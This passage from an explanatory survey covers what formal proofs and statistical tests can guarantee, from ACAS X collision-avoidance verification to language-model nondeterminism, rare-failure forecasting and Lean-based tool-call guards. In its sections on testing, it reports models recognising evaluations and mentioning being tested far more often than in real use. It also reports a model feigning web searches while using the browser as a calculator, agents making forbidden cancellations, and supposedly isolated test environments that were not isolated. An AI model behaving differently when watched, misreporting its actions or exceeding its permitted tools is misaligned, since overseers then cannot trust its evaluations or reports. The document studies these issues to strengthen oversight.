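| Murray's rounding allowance | Every representable input within the radius, and any order of additions | Separate rounding of each operation, and a correct Python certifier | Over 4 million weights |
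| Software verification of C code | The number format and order of operations in that code | The compiler, the maths library and the verifier itself | Up to 170,000 parameters, though the tools solved few tasks on complete networks |
| Mixed-integer programs (FMIPVerify) | Rounding, through intervals | That the intervals contain the machine's results | Networks for 7 × 7 images |
| Bit-exact solvers | Every bit of the integer calculation | That the chip follows the stated rounding rules | 52,650 parameters at 6 bits |
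| JET | The verifier's own rounding | That the network behaves like a function on real numbers | Benchmark networks that encode logical formulas |
| Running every input | The complete implementation | Repeatable results, and few possible inputs | ACAS Xu, with five inputs and 300 units per network |
| Compact proofs | Average accuracy over a finite set of inputs | That rounding doesn't matter | Small transformers that find the largest number |
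| TorchLean | The network's definition and, in some modes, its 32-bit arithmetic | The chip, GPU code, fast numbers and imported files | MNIST networks, with 6 of 30 tasks verified |

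## What happens to a guarantee when the description of the environment is wrong?

Running a network on every possible input, as Jia and Rinard proposed for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, shows exactly what advice it gives for each combination of distance, speed and direction. It doesn't show that the other aircraft is at the measured distance, or that following the advice will prevent a collision. To prove that it will, engineers also have to describe the sensors, the pilot and the other aircraft mathematically. The guarantee then has the form "if the environment behaves as described, the property holds". Even a bit-exact proof about the network doesn't show that the environment behaves as described.

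If the description of the environment is wrong, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the deployment. The property may still hold, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to. For example, if a proof that two aircraft won't collide assumes that one of them flies straight, and that aircraft turns, it may happen to turn away from the other.

Some guarantees are also trivially easy to prove because their assumptions can't be met. No finite fleet of agents can obey the three supervision rules, so "if a finite fleet obeys the three rules, no agent ever sends a forbidden command" is a correct but worthless theorem. In practice the problem is usually milder, with each extra assumption making a proof easier but excluding some situations the system will meet.

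Some properties, such as "the program always stops within 1,000 steps", need no description of the surroundings. But a property about collisions or infections needs an account of how the system's outputs could lead to one. People often assume that an AI agent's test environment is isolated, meaning that nothing the agent does there can affect anything outside. In 2026, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, each reported that test environments believed to be isolated were not.

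### A theorem about two aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, to replace an older one. It gives the pilot vertical instructions, called advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses among them using a large table of scores, which its designers computed in advance by weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

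In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the development team to find out when this advice is safe. They define a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No system can always prevent that, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other. So for each advisory, the researchers worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which obeying the advisory prevents a collision.

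*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) writes the theorem for the simplest case in roughly this form, with L for "the advisory is safe here":

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

The part before the arrow requires a safe start and some simple conditions on the constants. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star lets the steps inside repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either keeps its current advisory (skip) or picks a new one that passes the test L. The pilot's acceleration then changes accordingly, and both aircraft move. The conclusion, nocol, means that the aircraft don't collide.

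The theorem has assumptions on both sides of the arrow. The safe start is on the left, and the equations in "motion" on the right describe the other aircraft as flying in a straight line at constant speed. If that aircraft turns, the theorem doesn't cover the encounter, even if the start was safe.

For a climb advisory, L compares the other aircraft's path with the lowest path that an obedient pilot could take. Suppose the pilot is flying level, is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), and reacts at once with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. Once the aircraft has reached the advised rate, its height gain after t seconds is at least

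25t − 25² / (2 × 8)

Another aircraft approaches head-on at the same altitude, with the gap closing at 600 feet per second. If it starts 6,500 feet away, it comes within 500 feet horizontally after 10 seconds. By then the pilot has climbed at least 211 feet, so the advisory is safe. If it starts 3,500 feet away, it reaches that distance after 5 seconds, when the pilot may have climbed only 86 feet, and the advisory fails the test.

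The definition of a safe region refers to infinitely many future moments. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a second formula that needs only arithmetic on the current positions and speeds, and proved in a theorem prover that the two are equivalent. Checking one line of the table then takes a single calculation, and the result covers every path the pilot may take while obeying.

The proof also assumes that the system knows all positions and speeds exactly, that the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn, and that the pilot obeys within a stated delay. Jeannin and colleagues defend the assumption of straight paths by pointing out that most planes fly straight most of the time, but that may be less true in the encounters that end in collisions.

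*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the assumption about the other aircraft by treating the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently. Because the theorem assumes less, it covers more encounters. But an advisory has to work against more of the other pilot's possible actions, so fewer advisories can pass verification.

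### Comparing the theorem with the table

The theorem is about safe regions and doesn't cover the table that ACAS X uses, so Jeannin and colleagues compared the table's advisories with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 states, or combinations of values, for which the table stores scores. They called a state a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety test there and another advisory would have passed.

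They found counterexamples in about 15.2 billion states (2.3%) when the pilot reacts after three seconds, and in 15.6 billion (2.4%) when the pilot reacts at once. Some of the remaining states are unsafe, because no advisory passes in them.

The percentages may also be too low. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) write in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, a longer version of the work, that this check covered only the states in which the previous output was "clear of conflict", about 196 billion. They again found around 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of those states. If the 2015 check had the same restriction, its rate was also about 8%.

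Some of the disagreements revealed real faults. In one, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another aircraft, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away horizontally, descends at the same rate. The horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second, so they pass after about 22 seconds. Without any advice, the pilot would pass about 1,000 feet above the other aircraft. But the table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off about 155 feet above the starting altitude, the other aircraft descends to about 89 feet above it, and they pass 66 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing. The designers, who had independently found behaviour of this kind in simulations, set out to improve the estimate.

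Many other disagreements were false alarms. The theorem requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. ACAS X, however, can issue a new advisory every second and often deliberately starts with a mild one. When the researchers simulated encounters based on the counterexamples, the full system resolved many of them with later advisories.

The 2016 version therefore adds a weaker test of whether a later advisory can still prevent the collision. If a state fails this test, it may already be too late to prevent one. Between 32 million and 899 million states, at most about 0.14% of the table, failed although a better advisory was available. The number depends on how fast the pilot reacts and how hard the aircraft may accelerate. Even these states may not all be dangerous, because Jeannin and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety but not that they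 are necessary.

The check took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each, and it covered only the stored states. ACAS X interpolates the scores between those states, so an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell even if it isn't best at any corner. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table "but not a verification". The comparison also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

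### Sixteen bugs outside the proofs

Software that runs only in a data centre also has an environment. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate separate computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Many were serious, with effects such as server crashes and wrong results for clients.

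Fonseca and colleagues attribute all 16 bugs to violated assumptions about things outside the verified parts. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none.

According to *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, such a system depends on the operating system handling packets as expected, the verifier working, and the specification requiring the right behavior. The notes' example is whether a system carries out each request at most once. Suppose a client asks a bank's server to withdraw €50, gets no reply because the network lost it, and sends the request again. If the specification doesn't cover repeated requests, a server that withdraws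 €100 still satisfies it.

The results suggest that once a proof exists, testing is most useful on the code at the boundary. Feeding that code malformed or repeated messages might find a bug quickly, whereas another month of testing the protocols would probably have found little.

### Checking the assumptions during a run

A system can also check its assumptions while it runs. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) write in *ModelPlex* that every description of a physical system differs somewhat from the real thing, and that when the two don't fit, "all bets are off". Their method turns a verified description into a monitor that checks whether the system still fits it.

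The monitor checks whether at least one run of the described system leads from the previous measurement to the current one. Before deployment, ModelPlex reduces this condition to a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. In the head-on encounter, the gap closes at a constant 600 feet per second, so if it was 6,500 feet a second ago, it has to be 5,900 feet now. If the reading is 5,800 feet, no run of the described system leads to it, so one of the aircraft must have turned or changed speed, or a sensor is wrong.

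A monitor can also check a command before the system carries it out. For ACAS X, Jeannin and colleagues suggest testing the table's final advisory against the safe regions and, if it fails, replacing it with a safe one.

What remains guaranteed after a failed check depends on what failed:

- **The command fails, but the surroundings still fit.** The system uses a safe command instead, and the guarantee continues. The ACAS X theorem allows any advisory that passes L, so it doesn't matter how the system came to choose it.
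- **The surroundings no longer fit.** The theorem covers the run only up to the last measurement that fitted. The system can switch to a cautious fallback, but whether that is safe needs a separate proof with assumptions that still hold.

In the second case the alarm may also come too late, because the monitor can detect a turn only after it has begun. Engineers therefore have to leave enough margin for the fallback to work. The weaker ACAS X test similarly checks whether a later advisory can still prevent the collision.

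A monitor can miss a failed assumption when its sensor is wrong. For example, a monitor that compares successive altimeter readings won't detect that an altimeter always reads 200 feet too high, because the changes between readings are correct. Like any monitor of an "always" requirement, it can report that an assumption has failed, but it can't confirm that the assumption will keep holding.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) combined such monitors with a proof that extends to the program the machine executes. They used three theorem provers and tried the result on ordinary robotics hardware. The robot's safety then depends on whether its physical surroundings match the description, which the monitors check during the run.

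### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose conditional guarantees of this kind for much more capable AI systems. They want each system to come with three things:

- a **world model**, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world
- a **safety specification**, which states in terms of that description which effects are acceptable
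- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model

They contrast this with testing, which can find unsafe behaviour but can't show that none is left. Their example is ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The lowest level leaves assumptions about the world implicit in the training data. Learned simulators that nobody can inspect rank higher, followed by descriptions that human experts have audited, and then descriptions proved to follow from the laws of physics. The highest level has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A guarantee at that level would not depend on a correct description of the environment, but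 few properties that people care about hold in every possible world.

The certificate can be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The definition also accepts a guarantee that holds only asymptotically, as the system gets more data or computation. Like other convergence results, such a guarantee doesn't by itself limit the risk in a run of fixed length.

One objection they discuss is that the world is too complex to describe accurately. They reply that the description can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps according to the world model, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Then the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least

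(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. If ε is one in a million, it is 99.9% for 1,000 steps. So the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε, which people have to estimate from experience because the proof can't supply it. An estimate from ordinary operation may be far too low when someone is looking for situations that the description gets wrong.

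One proposal for handling human behaviour is to list what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and require the system to be safe whichever of these things they do. This avoids having to predict which one they will choose. But the longer the list, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve.

They also argue that many of the most worrying loss-of-control scenarios involve an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if AI can become that capable, it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. This doesn't follow, because a network may predict the world well in a way that nobody can extract from its weights or check. The guarantee also has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

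Finally, they reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because people can test or monitor a written assumption, but writing it down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### Can anyone write the world model?

The software developer Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that there is no complete symbolic description of biology or human behaviour. One proposed application of formal proofs is a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make anything harmful. According to Dickson, predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating an entire human body, using data about its starting state that nobody can collect. Even if there were a proof, the buyer couldn't easily tell whether the machine they received matched the one described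 in the proof.

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that a description can be useful without being exact, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that could happen and perhaps more. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Ammann argues that to show a virus can't infect people, scientists only have to check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and cautious checks usually make errors of this kind.

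This answers the claim that a guarantee would require simulating the whole body, but the guarantee covers only infection by a virus, and a DNA sequence might do harm in some other way. It also requires a reliable method for predicting how proteins interact. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes what such proposals require of biology as wildly beyond the state of the art.

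In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, proposes avoiding the prediction by having the machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A verifier can check this without knowing any biology. The board would decide whether the sequences are harmless, and the proof assumes that its judgement is correct.

Dickson also assumes that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include a probability of harm, so a guarantee may limit the risk without eliminating it. This corrects Dickson's description of the 2024 paper, but proving a limit of one in a million still requires a world model that gets such small probabilities right.

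Ammann would also have a monitor compare the world model with what happens, and switch to a simpler backup system when they disagree. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still restore safety during the next couple of steps, not that the advanced system is always safe. A description that is accurate for a few seconds may be enough for this. However, the backup can't undo some actions, such as publishing a password.

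Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that monitoring is well worth planning for, but that anyone who really had a guarantee wouldn't need it. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but the guarantees in the proposal are conditional, and the monitor checks whether the condition holds.

Another of Hatfield-Dodds's criticisms is harder to answer. When supporters discuss feasibility, they point to closed, well-understood domains, but when they explain why the approach matters, they say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Ammann largely concedes the point about feasibility, saying that the approach suits power grids and supply chains but isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Ammann hopes that many narrow applications would together make a large difference, especially by securing critical software.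 Secure software would also make it harder for a powerful AI system to do damage, even if nobody can prove anything about the system itself.

Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair less than a year after the paper, because funders were already paying for projects that could test the approach. One of these funders was the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared. ACAS X shows what a convincing demonstration might look like and how much work it takes. Specialists had a precise definition of a collision, undisputed equations of motion and direct access to the designers. They still had to assume straight flight and perfect sensors, and many of the disagreements they found came from their own simplifications.

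## What can tests of a language model establish about its deployment?

Nobody has a formal description of everything a chatbot should and shouldn't say, so developers mostly rely on tests before they release a language model. A test is a limited number of runs with particular prompts, settings and hardware. Developers want to infer from those runs what will happen in millions or billions of later ones. The first problem is that the deployed system may differ slightly from the one they tested.

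### The same weights, different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. A setting called the temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0, the software picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

A language model often doesn't give the same answer to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses included 80 different answers. All began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

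The cause was the batch size, which affects the order of additions on a GPU. Users of a public service can't keep the batch size fixed, because it depends on how many other people are using the service.

A small rounding difference can change a model's output when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one run in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and another in which "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first answer therefore continued with "know" and the second with "have", and all the text after that word could differ too.

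Yuan and colleagues ran four networks with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which covered every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated the runs in a 32-bit number format, FP32, and two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. BF16 keeps fewer significant digits than FP16. The table shows the standard deviation of the accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of maths problems. The first two networks are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

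| Network | AIME'24, FP32 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | 5.74 | 9.15 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 6.00 | 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 1.30 | 1.92 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

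The 9.15-point figure is so large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On the larger MATH500, the same network's accuracy varied by about one point, but the wording of its answers varied much more. In BF16, over 90% of its answers differed between set-ups somewhere in the text, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Averaging over many runs removes most of the effect of rounding on scores. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling and ran every AIME'24 problem 64 times, the standard deviation across six set-ups was below 0.9 points for every network and format. Rounding seems to scatter the answers without making a network consistently better or worse. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that an average over many runs will hold on another GPU, but not that a single clean answer to one prompt will recur there.

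These experiments cover only 16-bit and 32-bit formats. Quantising the weights to 8 or 4 bits is a bigger change because it alters the weights themselves, so results for the original network may not hold for the quantised one.

### What repeatable answers cost

To prevent this, the lab uses GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller network, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one. The answers may still change on a different GPU or with a new software version.

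Running everything in FP32 also makes most answers repeatable, but according to Yuan and colleagues it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers differed between set-ups. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method for getting identical results on different generations of GPU by restricting all arithmetic to one standard operation that they all round in the same way.

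If answers are repeatable, a clean answer at temperature 0 shows that the deployed system will give the same answer to that exact prompt, but not what it will do if the user changes a word.

### What a test covers

A test of an AI agent covers certain prompts, with one temperature, one set of tools, one step limit and one system prompt. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user's first message. Changing any of these settings produces a new system, although some results may carry over.

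| Change after the test | What carries over |
|---|---|
| Batch size or type of GPU | Averages probably change little, but individual answers can differ |
| Quantised or retrained weights | Nothing for certain, because the network is different |
| Temperature | Nothing for certain, because the same probabilities now lead to different choices |
| New system prompt or tool | Nothing for certain, because the network receives new instructions or can take new actions |
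| Higher step limit | Results for the steps tested, if the agent doesn't know about the limit, but not for later steps |
| Different users | The system is the same, but the test prompts may no longer resemble its inputs |

It can be hard to guess whether changing a setting will raise or lower a network's failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the failure rates of three networks stayed about the same as the temperature rose, and a fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, failed less often. One might expect more failures, because a network picks unlikely tokens more often at higher temperatures. The comparison between networks also depended on whether gibberish counted as a failure.

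An AI product can change while keeping the same name. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models misbehaved in ChatGPT. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI updated the system prompt during those deployments, and the users' conversations may have changed too.

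### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a developer tests it on n independent random samples of those uses. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To get an upper limit on p, we look for the failure rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 5%. That means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

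p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of tests with n trials would be clean, meaning that they had no failures. So after a clean test, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows about 300 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million uses takes three million clean trials.

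Even when a published test finds no failures, the true failure rate could often still be quite high. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini misgraded nothing in 2,800 runs. By the formula, the model could still misgrade as often as about once in 930 runs.

Clean tests of two systems also can't show which one is safer. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a network, Qwen3-8B, to write safer code for comparing secret tokens, which are a kind of password. The code has to take equally long whether or not the tokens match, because otherwise its running time can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 runs, typically neither the original nor the fine-tuned network wrote code with this flaw, so the upper limit on the failure rate was 0.15% for both. It took a few hundred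 thousand runs to confirm that the fine-tuning had helped.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used a million samples per test and found no errors for some combinations of network and type of maths problem, but it still gives an upper limit of 5.3 errors per million for these combinations. The limit is higher than 3 per million because the paper uses a stricter confidence level, which replaces 5% with 0.5% in the derivation and so changes 3/n to 5.3/n.

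### When trials don't resemble use

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and developers can break this assumption without noticing. If they run 100 prompts 100 times each, they have 10,000 runs but only 100 independent prompts. Suppose 2% of users' prompts always cause a failure. A random selection of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of containing none of them, in which case none of the 10,000 runs fails. To calculate an upper limit on the share of such prompts, developers have to use n = 100, which gives 3% rather than 0.03%.

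The trials must also come from the same source as the real uses. If a company tests a tutoring assistant on schoolchildren's questions and then sells it to law firms, the test results don't limit how often the assistant could fail for lawyers. Attackers are a bigger problem because they don't choose prompts at random. Even if only one prompt in a million causes a failure, an attacker who finds one can send it every time.

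More trials don't help if the system behaves differently in tests than in deployment. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to another copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. It relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

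A network that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily use that ability, but there is some evidence that networks do. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. If a network behaves better when it recognises a test, repeating that test a million times makes the measured failure rate very precise but doesn't bring it closer to the rate in deployment.

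### Testing on real conversations

Williams and colleagues therefore tried to make the test look like real use. They took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. Another model then counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used these counts to forecast the new model's behaviour in deployment, and later compared the forecasts with real use. The new model showed signs of thinking it was being tested at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

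The main forecasts, for GPT-5.4, were fixed before its behavior in real use was examined. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time.

But for GPT-5.4, it worked about as well to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model. The new method beat this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on the overall measure that the team had chosen in advance. It was more useful for the kinds whose rates had changed by at least half, beating the assumption for 8 out of 11.

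The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the software in the test and in the product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

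After GPT-5.4's release, they also checked about 700,000 samples of real use for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. With 95% confidence, this rules out new kinds that occur more than once in about 35,000 replies. The 3/n formula would give a limit of once in 233,000, but it applies only if the checker recognises every failure. They assume only that their checker notices a new kind once there are ten examples of it, and they allow for up to ten new kinds. A kind that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average, so the chance of fewer than ten examples is about 0.5% for each kind, or at most about 5% across ten kinds.

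Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased agent access to the real services could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, and even supposedly isolated environments didn't prevent such harm in the incidents of 2026. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' replies. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls, a GPT-5.4 judge comparing real and simulated runs picked the real one only about half the time.

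Simulating conversations can't measure very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Extrapolating to more queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. A query that produces a harmless answer in the test may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. Researchers can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to write it.

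They then look at how p, the probability for the riskiest query, grows with the number of queries. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, −ln p should shrink by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the made-up example below, the factor is 3/4. The first two rows come from a test with 1,000 queries, and the other two are forecasts.

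| Queries | −ln p | Chance that the riskiest query produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest test queries and used it to forecast whether several Claude models would give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The tests had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the forecasts were for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

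The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the network's answers. Unlike the 3/n limit, they have no confidence level. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries too, with only slightly more extrapolation. They may be right, but the pattern could break down beyond the range they checked, and few developers could afford the tests needed to find out where.

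Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a known failure occurs after fine-tuning has made it rare. They reverse the shift that fine-tuning made in the network's token probabilities and continue past the original network's probabilities until the failure is common enough to count. They then calculate how quickly the failure becomes rarer as the probabilities move back toward those of the fine-tuned network, and extrapolate to that network.

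The estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement in 37 of 41 cases. About 1,000 labelled runs were enough to estimate the rate of failures as rare as one in 100,000, whereas direct measurement would take hundreds of thousands of runs. However, the developer needs access to both networks and has to know which failure to look for, and the estimated rate applies only to the prompts tested.

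Other methods devote more of the testing to runs that are likely to fail. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, regularly shift their sampling towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion by breaking a rare event into more likely steps. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a million might consist of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten.

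### Proofs about short answers

For very short answers, a program can search the possible outputs instead of sampling them. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a network's answer to a given prompt will pass an automatic check.

At each step, the program extends the most probable unfinished text by one token and records the probabilities. Suppose the acceptable answers it has found have a total probability of 60% and the unacceptable ones 25%. The unfinished texts account for the remaining 15%, so the probability of an acceptable answer is between 60%, if all of them turn out unacceptable, and 75%, if all turn out acceptable. Limits calculated this way are correct whenever the program stops.

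Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether five language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters would leak email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, many with system prompts designed to provoke bad answers. They called a prompt safe if the model had at least a 90% probability of giving an acceptable answer, and risky otherwise. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 279 prompts risky and one safe for Llama-3.3-70B, and left 20 undecided. For Qwen3-30B, it proved 93 risky and 74 safe, and left 133 undecided.

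BEAVER is therefore better at showing that a network is bad than at certifying that it is good. A "safe" prompt may still lead to an unacceptable answer one time in ten. For Qwen3-30B's toxicity results, the average gap between the upper and lower limits was 22 percentage points, far too wide to rule out a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers.

The guarantee covers only the tested weights and prompts at temperature 1, and answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens, depending on the task. If the checker misses a toxic sentence, the proof does too. Checking a prompt takes about two minutes, and the search grows rapidly as answers get longer. The token probabilities also come from a particular machine, and Yuan and colleagues found that they change with the set-up, so limits from one set-up aren't strictly valid for another.

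### Proofs about tool calls

Proofs can establish more about an agent's actions than about its free text because a tool call is much simpler. It consists of the name of a tool and a few values, such as a booking number and an amount. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes how agents break rules when nothing checks these calls. For example, a customer-service agent may cancel a non-refundable booking because the booking tool accepts any correctly formatted request. The rule against such cancellations exists only in a document that the network is supposed to follow.

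*LEANGUARD* (2026) puts a guard between the network and its tools. The guard lets a call through only if it satisfies a policy written in Lean, the proof assistant that TorchLean also uses. On τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. Their success rate on the tasks didn't change significantly when the guard's refusals included an explanation.

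This count of zero violations follows from how the system works, unlike the zero from a clean test. The guard blocks every forbidden call, however the network came to propose it, so the guarantee holds at any temperature and on any GPU. It also holds if developers retrain the network, as with the output filter that Melo and colleagues suggest. But the experiment used the Lean policy to decide which calls were violations, so it couldn't reveal a rule that the policy leaves out or gets wrong.

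Most companies write their policies in ordinary language, and several projects use language models to translate them into formal ones. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a model writes both the policy code and the formal conditions that code should meet, and a verifier proves that the code meets them. In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes rules, and a solver looks for gaps and conflicts. The solver can do this before deployment because the rules refer only to a finite set of possible records describing the situation.

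The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) checks each call against facts from tool results and the user's messages, but ignores the network's own claims. If the network wrongly states that the customer has a refundable ticket, the gate's decision doesn't change. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that its translated rules cover substantially more of a written policy than earlier hand-written ones. The proof doesn't cover any part of the policy that the translation misses.

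| System | What the guarantee covers | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | The probability that a short answer to a given prompt is acceptable | The checker, the weights and the computed token probabilities |
| *LEANGUARD* | Every tool call that goes through the guard | That the Lean policy says what the company means |
| *VeriGuard* | The policy code, which meets its formal conditions | That the conditions match the original request |
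| *ActGov* | The rules, for every possible record | That the records contain everything relevant |
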